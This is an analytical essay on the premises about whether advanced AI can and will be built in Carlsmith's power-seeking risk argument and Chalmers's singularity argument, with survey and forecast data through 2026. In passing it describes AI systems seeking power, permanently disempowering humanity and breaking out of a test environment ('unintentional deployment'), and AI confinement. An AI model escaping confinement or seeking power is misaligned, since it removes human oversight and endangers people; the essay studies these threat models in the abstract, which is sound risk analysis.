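# Whether Advanced AI Can and Will Be Built: Two Premises in Stepwise Arguments for AI Existential Risk

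## How a stepwise risk argument treats the building of advanced AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would qualify, and many writers hold that a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs would too.

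Some people who worry about existential risk from AI make a general argument that humans dominate the planet largely because of their minds, so making agents with much better minds is dangerous. Others make a stepwise argument, in which they break the worry into numbered premises and usually assign each one a probability. The early premises tend to be about whether dangerous AI will be built. A feasibility premise is that some dangerous kind of AI will become technically possible and affordable by a given date. An incentives premise is that the people able to build and deploy such AI will then have strong reasons to do so.

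Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) offers both the general picture and a stepwise argument with six premises. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and philosophers still use it. Thorstad (2026) criticises the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and uses Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation.

Carlsmith uses "misaligned behaviour" to mean behaviour that an AI system's designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An employee who gives a bad presentation has failed at the job, while one who cleverly steals from the company is misaligned. Thorstad points out that some authors apply the word to an AI's goals and others to its behaviour. Power-seeking is an active effort to gain or keep power, which here means things that help with almost any aim, such as money,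 computing resources or influence over people. An AI can be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town and neglects another. That could do real harm, but the system is not trying to gain anything more than it already has, and operators can take back control of the grid.

### The six premises

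The argument concerns what will happen by 2070, a date Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. It also concerns a particular kind of AI, which he calls an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system has three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give whoever does them well a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. This is a lower bar than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", and Carlsmith sets it low on purpose. Many smaller systems working together can meet it.
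- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does this, and a thermostat does not. A program that writes out a business plan on request does not count either, unless it chooses its output to further some objective of its own.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. It could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo fails here, since its model ends at the edge of the board.

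The table gives the six premises in plain words, with Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities and the result of multiplying them down the column.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
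| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in misaligned ways, with more than $1 trillion of damage between them. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%, which Carlsmith treats as a rough description of his own state of mind. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not quite fit the premises, and his low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the individual premises, so it does not show whether he had become more confident that APS systems would be built or more worried about what happens afterwards.

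The probabilities for the feasibility and incentives premises multiply to 52%, and those for the other four premises multiply to just under 10%. Someone who accepted the other four probabilities, but was certain that APS systems would become feasible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, would therefore put the risk at about 10%.

A major reason people write stepwise arguments is to find out where they disagree. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith said the detailed version of his argument should make it easier "to really pin down which claims are doing what work" and where a listener might disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben each use Carlsmith's numbers for all but one premise, and both put the risk at 1%. Ana gives 13% to the premise that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. Ben gives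 8% to the premise about disempowering humanity, because he expects people to contain the damage. They reach the same total for different reasons, so a sudden leap in AI capabilities should change Ana's estimate a great deal but might not change Ben's at all. They wouldn't learn this if they told each other only "1%" or "a small risk".

### Why each probability is conditional

Apart from the feasibility premise, every probability in the table is conditional: it says how likely the premise is on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true. The 80% for strong incentives is the probability that they exist in a world where people can build APS systems and afford to. In symbols, with a vertical bar for "given that":

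P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

This rule of probability holds for any six claims. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives the right answer only when the claims are independent, and claims about the future of AI usually aren't. In an extreme case, three premises are each 50% likely and are either all true or all false. The chance that all three are true is then 50%, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives 12.5%.

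Carlsmith's own appendix has a milder example, involving the incentives premise. When he tries a shorter version of the argument without that premise, his probability for the premise about the difficulty of alignment drops from 40% to 35%. He explains that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a misaligned one is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Although he does not state it, his figures imply a probability of about 15% in the one-fifth of cases without strong incentives, since it is 40% in the other four-fifths and 35% overall. The incentives premise is therefore a factor in its own right and also raises the probability of a later factor.

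Thorstad restates the six premises with labels ("Possibility", "Incentives" and so on) and drops the conditions, as he says in a footnote. This is harmless in a paper about whether particular premises are true, but a reader who wanted to assign probabilities to the premises and multiply them would have to put the conditions back.

Conditioning each premise on the earlier ones is hard in practice. To assign a probability to the fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world in which APS systems are feasible, people have strong reasons to build them, alignment has proved hard and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then estimate what happens next. Carlsmith concedes that people may not manage this and may treat the premises as less connected than they are. He also concedes that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case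 adding premises will lower the total regardless of their content. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%. The multiple-stage objection is that this makes the result misleadingly low. Carlsmith answers that an argument with very few premises has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many things must all happen for its conclusion to be true.

The conclusion could come true even if a premise is false, so Carlsmith describes his 5% estimate as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, he suggests that people might develop and deploy dangerous APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so.

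### Can, should, does, deploys

That example depends on a distinction which discussions of AI risk often blur. Four separate claims are in play:

- people can build a certain kind of AI, at a cost they can bear;
- they have strong reasons to build it;
- somebody does build it;
- somebody deploys it.

Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point when a system leaves the laboratory or test environment and gets real influence in the world, even if only because people follow its instructions.

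A household robot, an example he uses for a related purpose, shows how each claim can hold while the next one fails. Engineers might know how to make a robot that cleans an entire house and costs no more than a family car. There may still be little reason to make one, because a cheap robot vacuum, a dishwasher and a washing machine already do most of the cleaning. Even if households would pay well for the full robot, manufacturers might not build it, perhaps because the law forbids machines that strong in homes, or because every firm that could make one fears lawsuits. Or a firm might build a working robot, find in testing that it is a danger to cats, and never release it.

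The same gaps can exist for APS systems. Just as the vacuum and the dishwasher do the housework, collections of specialised AI systems might do the valuable work without anyone needing an APS system, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously. The robot that stays in the laboratory corresponds to his remark that if planes kept crashing, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes.

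The analogy fails at the last step. Unlike a cleaning robot, a capable enough AI system might break out of its test environment and gain influence in the world without anyone having decided to deploy it. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment".

Of the four claims, feasibility and incentives are the first and second of his six premises. When he introduces the second premise, he writes of strong incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but when he scores it he writes only "build", which shows how easily the two are conflated. He mentions deployment in the fourth premise as an adjective ("some deployed APS systems"), and he never states as a premise that anyone builds APS systems.

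We can call that missing claim the building step. Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise must already allow for the chance that nobody builds such a system, because a system has to be built before it can be deployed. But his reasons for that figure hardly address this chance. He writes that, given strong incentives and hard alignment, "we're likely building systems" that are misaligned and tempting to use. His reasons for doubt are that people may respond to early failures, that the systems may be limited in what they can do, and that everyone has an interest in avoiding trillion-dollar mistakes. He doesn't separately discuss the case in which people could build APS systems and have strong reasons to, but still don't.

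### Argued, borrowed, declared or unstated

A probability in a table does not show how the premise is supported. A text can treat a premise in four ways. The premise is *argued* if the author gives reasons for it, *borrowed* if the author takes it from a cited source, *declared* if the author states it as an assumption, and *unstated* if the argument relies on it but the author never states it.

All of these can be respectable, but they need different checks. If the premise is argued, the reader can weigh the reasons. A borrowed premise is only as good as its source, and the reader also has to check whether the source was forecasting the same thing. A declared premise makes the conclusion conditional, so anyone who rejects the assumption can set the conclusion aside without finding a mistake in the argument. Leaving a necessary premise out of the multiplication, unstated, has the same effect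 as giving it a probability of 100%. If Carlsmith's six probabilities had not accounted for the building step, and a reader thought that step only 50% likely, the total would fall from about 5% to about 2.6%.

Authors sometimes say themselves how well each premise is supported. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper, sets out one sceptical argument as numbered premises. It treats two of them as supported by earlier discussion, another as plausible on independent grounds, and the last as open to debate.

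Carlsmith's report is less tidy, though he is candid about most of this. His feasibility premise relies largely on other people's work. The 65% is his own forecast, but he does not set out his reasoning and refers readers to his colleagues' investigations and other people's estimates. For the incentives premise, he simply states that people will have strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general, then argues that this will favour APS systems in particular. The premise that people will actually build these systems is missing from his numbered list. He states it only near the end of the report, in a passage about the moral status of AI, where he says he has been assuming that at least some people will "barrel ahead anyway". This is far from the premises that depend on it, and he does not give it a probability of its own.

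Thorstad's restatement omits even that remark. His list goes from strong incentives to the difficulty of alignment to the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power, without stating that anyone will build those systems. A few pages later he does state this as a premise, that humanity will soon "develop and deploy" a wide range of misaligned agents, but he objects only to the word "misaligned". He mentions or develops some way of resisting each of Carlsmith's premises except Incentives.

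## Chalmers's 2010 argument and its "absent defeaters" clause

In *The Singularity* (2010), which predates Carlsmith's argument, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that within a few centuries there will be machines far more intelligent than any person, "absent defeaters". This condition covers the building step, since a defeater is roughly anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to make intelligent machines.

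Chalmers took the idea from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines. If each new machine designs a better one, the result is an intelligence explosion, which Chalmers also calls a singularity. He wrote the argument out as premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He uses three levels:

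- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument then goes:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, there will soon be AI+, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, absent defeaters.

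It follows that, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, though Chalmers thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. He deliberately made these periods generous. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

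### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is based on brain emulation, simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey natural laws, and that people will have the capacity to emulate it within centuries. If they do emulate it, there will be AI. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

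Some philosophers deny that this would work. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose hold that human thought involves something no algorithm can do. Chalmers answers that his argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers might build a device that uses them too. John Searle objects that an emulation could behave like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system that merely acted superintelligent would still transform the world. He takes more seriously the possibility that a nonphysical mind steers the brain and that nobody can reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this but considers the question unsettled.

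The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later published 26 responses to the paper, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). One respondent, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate in the time Chalmers's argument allowed. Chalmers replied that he expected people to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates.

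His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. The weak point is that evolution may have succeeded by luck. In their response, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that intelligence almost never evolves, even on suitable planets. Anyone asking the question would still live on a planet where it had evolved, so our existence is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. They also discussed evidence that it may not be so rare, such as its separate evolution in octopuses. Chalmers still found the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but in 2012 he moved it to a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

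If its premises are true, the emulation argument shows that human-level AI is possible and describes a way to build it without understanding how intelligence works. The evolutionary argument shows at most that intelligence can arise without a designer, and therefore that a designer might produce it. It doesn't show which method would work. Neither argument addresses cost, which is half of Carlsmith's feasibility premise. Chalmers usually treats a shortage of resources as a defeater, though he admits that it could also be described as a lack of capacity.

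The emulation argument also has a gap between its second and third steps. People will have the capacity to emulate a brain, and if they emulate one there will be AI, but no premise states that they will emulate one. Chalmers fills this gap with what he calls a definitional claim, that absent defeaters, systems use their relevant capacities. The evolutionary argument needs the same claim, since it shows only that we "can produce AI".

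### The clause at every later step

Chalmers expects AI to lead to AI+ because most ways of making AI are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve the method to get a more intelligent result. A learning algorithm is extendible. Having babies, the standard method of producing human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, since (as he notes) better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. But he thinks emulations would help researchers find an extendible method.

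To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ and each of its successors can design a system more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount, enough steps will reach AI++. The thesis could be false. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% improvement makes possible only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks this step, arguing that it needs implausible assumptions about growth.

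Even if the thesis is true, it concerns only what each system could design. Chalmers again needs the definitional claim to conclude that each system does design its successor, so the "absent defeaters" clause applies separately to every generation. If reaching AI++ takes 100 generations and each has an independent 1% chance of deciding not to continue, the series has only about a 37% chance of reaching AI++.

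An advanced machine might well decide not to build a smarter successor. MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009) imagines a machine that works out that the sun will eventually burn out, concludes that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and plays video games for the rest of its existence. The article suggests that designers build in a desire to create smarter machines, which each machine would pass on to the next. Chalmers considers the reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create better AI+ would be enough. He thinks this may be correct if that system comes first, but other AI+ systems may be able to block it if it comes later.

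### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines defeaters as "anything that prevents intelligent systems (human or artificial) from manifesting their capacities" to create intelligent systems. He explains in a footnote that someone who has the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. So when people don't use a capacity, they must lack either sufficient motivation or favourable circumstances.

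Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as shortages of energy or money, or a disaster like a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. Chalmers can't rule out a disaster, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

Motivational defeaters are cases in which people or machines lack the motivation to build, or have a motivation against it. He names two:

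- **Disinclination.** Most people might not want to create AI or AI+ as the prospect gets closer. AI+ systems might not want successors either, because people designed them that way or because they see that successors would be against their interests.
- **Active prevention.** People might use legal, financial or military means to stop the research. Chalmers finds this "entirely possible" but doubts that it would work for ever.

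Active prevention fits awkwardly under motivation. If a government bans research that a laboratory wants to continue, the government has a motive against building AI, but for the laboratory the ban is an unfavourable circumstance. The label "motivational" can fit humanity as a whole and still obscure the fact that some people badly want to build advanced AI.

Chalmers thinks that motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. As evidence about people's choices, he reports a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, who agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This is a good reason to expect an arms race, but an informal conversation is weak evidence of what governments would do.

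People who restate the argument can easily lose this half of the clause. In a University of Notre Dame lecture, the conclusion is that AI will exist "barring catastrophes of the sort already mentioned". That wording describes a nuclear war much better than a decision not to build AI.

### Whether the clause is fair

Before the paper came out, Chalmers gave the argument as a talk at the City University of New York, where he heard the objection that the clause makes it trivial. If a defeater is anything people or nature could put in the way, the argument amounts to "this will happen, unless something stops it from happening", which is true of nearly everything.

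The paper has a decent answer. A defeater has to prevent someone from using a capacity they have, so not everything that would prevent a singularity counts. If nobody can emulate a brain, or if human intelligence is already near the maximum, then one of Chalmers's premises is false and he can't use the clause to rescue it. He calls these "structural obstacles" and argues against them at length. So even with the clause, the argument makes quite bold claims about what people and machines will be able to do.

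The complaint is much stronger as a point about choice. Suppose engineers could build a full-size copy of the Great Pyramid within the next century. Then, by Chalmers's standard, there will be a second Great Pyramid by then, absent defeaters. That claim is true, but it gives little reason to expect a second pyramid, because the most likely defeater is that nobody wants one.

In the same way, Chalmers's first premise could be true in a world that builds AI as soon as it can, and equally true in a world that signs a ban and keeps to it for a thousand years. To get a forecast from it, a reader has to multiply:

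P(AI is built) = P(people gain the capacity) × P(no defeater, given the capacity)

A reader who put the probabilities at 90% and 50% would get 45%. Chalmers's arguments bear on the probability of the capacity, and he gives no figure for the chance of avoiding defeaters. His estimate of better than even odds before 2100 omits the "absent defeaters" clause, so it presumably already allows for defeaters, but he doesn't say by how much.

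His footnote also doesn't allow a distinction between having strong reasons to build something and building it. If a laboratory has the capacity, favourable circumstances and a very strong incentive but still doesn't build, then by Chalmers's definition it was not "sufficiently" motivated. The phrase "absent defeaters" therefore covers both Carlsmith's incentives premise and the building step.

Chalmers argues that people can build AI and openly assumes that they will. Carlsmith has a similar proviso about deliberate choice, while the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat a ban as a separate way for humanity to survive. Chalmers's assumption is a problem only for readers who ignore it and think he has shown that AI++ is coming.

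### What the replies add

Most of the sceptics Chalmers answered in 2012 doubted whether people could build advanced AI, rather than whether they would choose to. In *Introduction*, a guide to the responses, the issue's guest editor Awret (2012) notes that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan considered motivational defeaters, while the writer Pamela McCorduck and the AI researcher Drew McDermott thought structural problems were more likely.

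The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), complained that the argument "proves both too much and too little". He reasoned that if superintelligence is likely, superintelligent beings have probably already run many simulations of worlds like ours, and we are probably living in one. Our creators would then have a motive to destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. Prinz was therefore predicting a catastrophe, which is a defeater, and he added that we may destroy ourselves first through disease, environmental damage or weapons.

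Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching most of them, much as a scientist leaves a program running overnight, and that an unwatched simulation poses little danger to its creators. On the more ordinary disasters he wrote "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. His position is consistent, but the condition weakens the conclusion so much that Prinz could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still expect that AI++ will never exist.

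Elsewhere in the reply, Chalmers does predict what people will choose. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would stop anyone from building more AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubted that it would work, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, someone would probably have a more intelligent system that it couldn't control. An enormous worldwide effort might avoid this, but a single breakaway project could ruin it. Chalmers also responded to Roman Yampolskiy, another AI researcher, who had written about confining advanced AI. He wrote that it is "probably inevitable that someone will produce an unconfined AI+ system".

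These remarks could be developed into an argument for the building step. Preventing advanced AI would require stopping every group with the means and the desire to build it, since one such group is enough. The argument is weaker if only a few very large organisations have the means, because there are then fewer groups to stop. Chalmers makes the remarks while discussing how to manage advanced AI, and doesn't use them to support his premises or to remove the clause.

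### An intelligence explosion is not a catastrophe

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will exist, which is not a claim about existential risk. He writes that an intelligence explosion could cure every known disease and end poverty, or could end the human race, and he doesn't try to settle whether it would be good or bad overall. Someone could accept his whole argument and look forward to the result. Reaching Carlsmith's conclusion would take further premises about the machines' goals and whether people can control them. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI++, since APS systems can fall far short of it.

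Chalmers lists disasters among the defeaters and allows that artificial systems might cause them. If an AI+ destroyed humanity and itself before designing anything smarter, the disaster would count as a defeater because it would prevent AI++ from ever arriving.

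## Carlsmith's first premise: advanced agentic AI becomes possible and affordable

Carlsmith's feasibility premise has a deadline, 2070, and a price limit, which make it harder to satisfy than Chalmers's first premise. But it is easier to satisfy in another way, because an APS system can be worse than an ordinary person at everything outside its few powerful tasks.

Carlsmith discusses this premise for about half a page and gives it a probability of 65%. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but he thinks a figure below 10% would be "weirdly confident". He adds that the difficulty of forecasting doesn't justify assuming that the probability is very low. His view is based partly on research then under way at Open Philanthropy, including work by Ajeya Cotra, David Roodman and Tom Davidson. He also cites figures from a model Cotra published in 2020, the public forecasting platform Metaculus,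 and a 2017 survey of AI researchers.

| Source | Event | Figure Carlsmith gives |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | Transformative AI by 2070 | more than 65% |
| Metaculus, April 2021 | "Human-machine intelligent parity" by 2040 | 54% |
| Metaculus, April 2021 | The first AGI is publicly known | median date of 2038 |
| Survey of researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 | more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question |
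| Survey of researchers | "Full automation of labor" by 2066 | 3% or 10%, depending on the question |

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, but most describe a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

These events all differ from the one in Carlsmith's premise, and most look harder to achieve. If machines could do every task better than human workers, they could presumably also make plans and understand power, because some people do those things for a living. So anyone who gives that event more than a 50% chance by 2066 should give APS systems at least the same chance by 2070. The 3% for full automation isn't evidence that APS systems are unlikely, since APS systems could arrive long before machines can do every job.

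The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. The researchers thought machines were several times more likely to be able to do every task by 2066 than every job, though the two abilities sound very similar. Carlsmith calls their views "notably inconsistent" and says the specific numbers shouldn't get much weight. That leaves Cotra's model, the Metaculus forecasts and his own judgement. It also matters whether his sources were forecasting what people *could* build or what they *would* build.

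### What the forecasters assumed about choice

Early in his report, before giving his 65% estimate, Carlsmith makes a more general prediction. He writes that "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress", people will probably be able at some point to create agents whose abilities rival or exceed their own, "if we so choose".

People might choose to stop the research and so never learn how to build advanced agentic AI, which would affect whether it is feasible. They might also learn how and choose not to build it, but that choice belongs to the separate premise about whether it will be built.

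The condition serves much the same purpose as Chalmers's "absent defeaters", but Carlsmith attaches it to a prediction with no date and doesn't repeat it in his six premises or next to the 65%. Read literally, the 65% is unconditional, so it should already be reduced to allow for wars, economic collapse and bans that would keep APS systems out of reach until after 2070. He doesn't say how much he reduced it for these.

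The survey was different, because its organisers told respondents to leave some of this out. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run it several times since 2016. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to the group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording. The survey defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The organisers told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and asked them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

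A nuclear war would clearly be such a disruption. It is less clear whether a ban on advanced AI would count, since nearly all human scientific activity could continue under it. Some respondents may have assumed there would be no ban, and others may have lowered their estimates to allow for one.

The organisers were more careful with narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. They defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year "if they chose to", and told respondents to ignore whether it would choose to. This removes the final decision about whether to build, but the answers still depend on earlier decisions, because a laboratory can only be within a year of success if people have already paid for years of chips, data and research.

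In 2023 the combined forecast reached 50% for every task in 2047 and for every occupation in 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are so far apart, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption about scientific activity, so some respondents may have allowed for a serious disruption to science when answering the question about full automation of labour. Respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions, or become more cautious after working through particular jobs.

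The answers also depend on how the question is asked. The organisers asked half the respondents for the probability of an event by a given year, and the other half for the year in which it would reach a given probability. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. A similar split probably explains why Carlsmith has two figures for each event. The appendix to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median answer of a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years of the 2016 survey, which matches the higher of his two figures for 2066.

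Cotra's model is about feasibility in a more literal sense. It gives the probability that the computing power needed to build transformative AI would be within reach in a given year. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, she started with the amount of computing needed to train such a system using the methods of 2020. She estimated this from several biological comparisons, which is why people call the model "biological anchors" or "bio anchors". She then estimated when someone could obtain that much computing, using three forecasts:

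- hardware prices, which determine how much computing a dollar buys;
- willingness to spend, the amount that a developer would pay to train one system;
- algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much computing a given result takes.

The largest affordable training run in a given year is roughly the amount someone will spend multiplied by the computing a dollar buys. Transformative AI becomes feasible when that exceeds the computing needed to train it, which shrinks as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes this approach as treating computing power as a key bottleneck.

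Cotra's model includes a forecast of how much people will be willing to spend, so it makes a large assumption about human choices even though its output looks purely technical. It assumes that people will keep paying for bigger training runs, though not that anyone will decide to make transformative AI in particular. If companies lost interest in 2030, the projected date would be later even if chips and algorithms improved exactly as she expected.

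The Metaculus forecasts, by contrast, are for the date when the first AGI becomes publicly known, so forecasters had to consider whether anyone would build it as well as whether anyone could. AGI must be feasible before it can be built, so the probability that it is feasible by a given date must be at least as high as the probability that somebody has built it by then. The Metaculus figures are therefore conservative for Carlsmith's purposes.

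Carlsmith therefore uses three forecasts to support a claim about what people can do. One is about what they will be able to afford, one is about what they will actually build, and one is about what they could build if science isn't disrupted. This isn't a serious mistake, since he uses the forecasts only as rough guides. But a reader would make a serious mistake by entering a number from a conditional forecast in the first row of Carlsmith's table and ignoring the condition.

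To put the condition back, a reader can split the probability in two. If a "halt" is any long interruption to AI research, whatever its cause, then:

P(feasible by 2070) = P(no halt) × P(feasible | no halt) + P(halt) × P(feasible | halt)

Suppose someone thinks that APS systems have an 80% chance of becoming feasible by 2070 if nothing halts the research and a 20% chance if something does, and puts the chance of a halt at 25%. The total is 60% plus 5%, or 65%, which is Carlsmith's figure. That figure could therefore come from someone who is quite confident about the technology but has real doubts about whether people will keep working on it, or from someone who never thought about a halt and is less sure about the technology.

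### Feasibility depends on earlier investment

Whether people can build and afford an APS system by 2070 depends on what they spend before then, even though budgets have no bearing on whether such a system is physically possible.

AI researchers seem to agree that money matters to AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of one input: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but on average they considered every input important, including funding. The survey is weaker evidence of how much funding matters, because individual answers varied enormously and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood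 the question.

The following numbers are illustrative. "Effective compute" means computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a developer who needs half as much computing for the same result has doubled its effective compute. Suppose an APS system needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best systems have, and that effective compute grows fivefold a year. A factor of 2 comes from rising budgets, and the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from cheaper computing and better algorithms. The wait is

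log(1,000) ÷ log(5) ≈ 4.3 years.

If developers freeze their budgets at today's level and everything else carries on as before, effective compute grows by only 2.5 times a year, and the wait becomes

log(1,000) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 7.5 years.

In the second case, nothing is banned, but developers hold their annual spending at its current level instead of increasing it, which adds more than three years.

Even this probably understates the effect, because developing cheaper chips and better algorithms costs money too. Chip makers build new factories because they expect customers, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the freeze also slowed these improvements from a factor of 2.5 a year to 1.5, the wait would be about 17 years.

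All three waits end long before 2070, the deadline in Carlsmith's argument. If APS systems need relatively little additional compute, spending affects when they arrive but hardly affects whether they arrive by then. Spending matters much more if they need far more compute. If an APS system needed a billion times more effective compute, the three waits would be about 13, 23 and 51 years, and the last, counted from 2026, would end after 2070.

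Policy makes a similar difference in *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project. The American and Chinese governments take decisive action, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, with no difference in the underlying science. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

Investment also links Carlsmith's first two premises. Developers fund advanced AI largely because they expect customers to want it, so if APS systems become feasible, people probably already had strong reasons to pursue them. The incentives premise should therefore be more probable in worlds where somebody has already paid for the research than in worlds chosen at random, which is another reason to keep it conditional on the feasibility premise.

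A ban can also affect different steps of the argument depending on its timing. If governments stop the research in 2028, while APS systems are still out of reach, the ban counts against the feasibility premise. If laboratories already know how to build them, the feasibility premise is true and the ban counts against the building step. Someone who lowers the probability of the feasibility premise to allow for early bans, and then lowers that of the building step to allow for every possible ban, has counted the early ones twice. An estimate can also leave bans out entirely, if it uses a forecast that assumes no slowdown and doesn't adjust for one later.

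### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts have moved a long way since Carlsmith wrote, though they still don't agree. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, reports that the surveyed researchers now see a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey that Carlsmith cites. The 50% date for the automation of every occupation is 2098, so there is still a strange gap between the two questions, now 56 years.

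AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, more than 18 months before publishing them, which makes them old by the standards of the field. It invited people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. As Portfolio notes, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at such venues. Those researchers may know more than others about what the newest systems can do, but they may also be more optimistic than the evidence justifies, as people often are about their own projects.

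Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a much shorter timeline in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They describe this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

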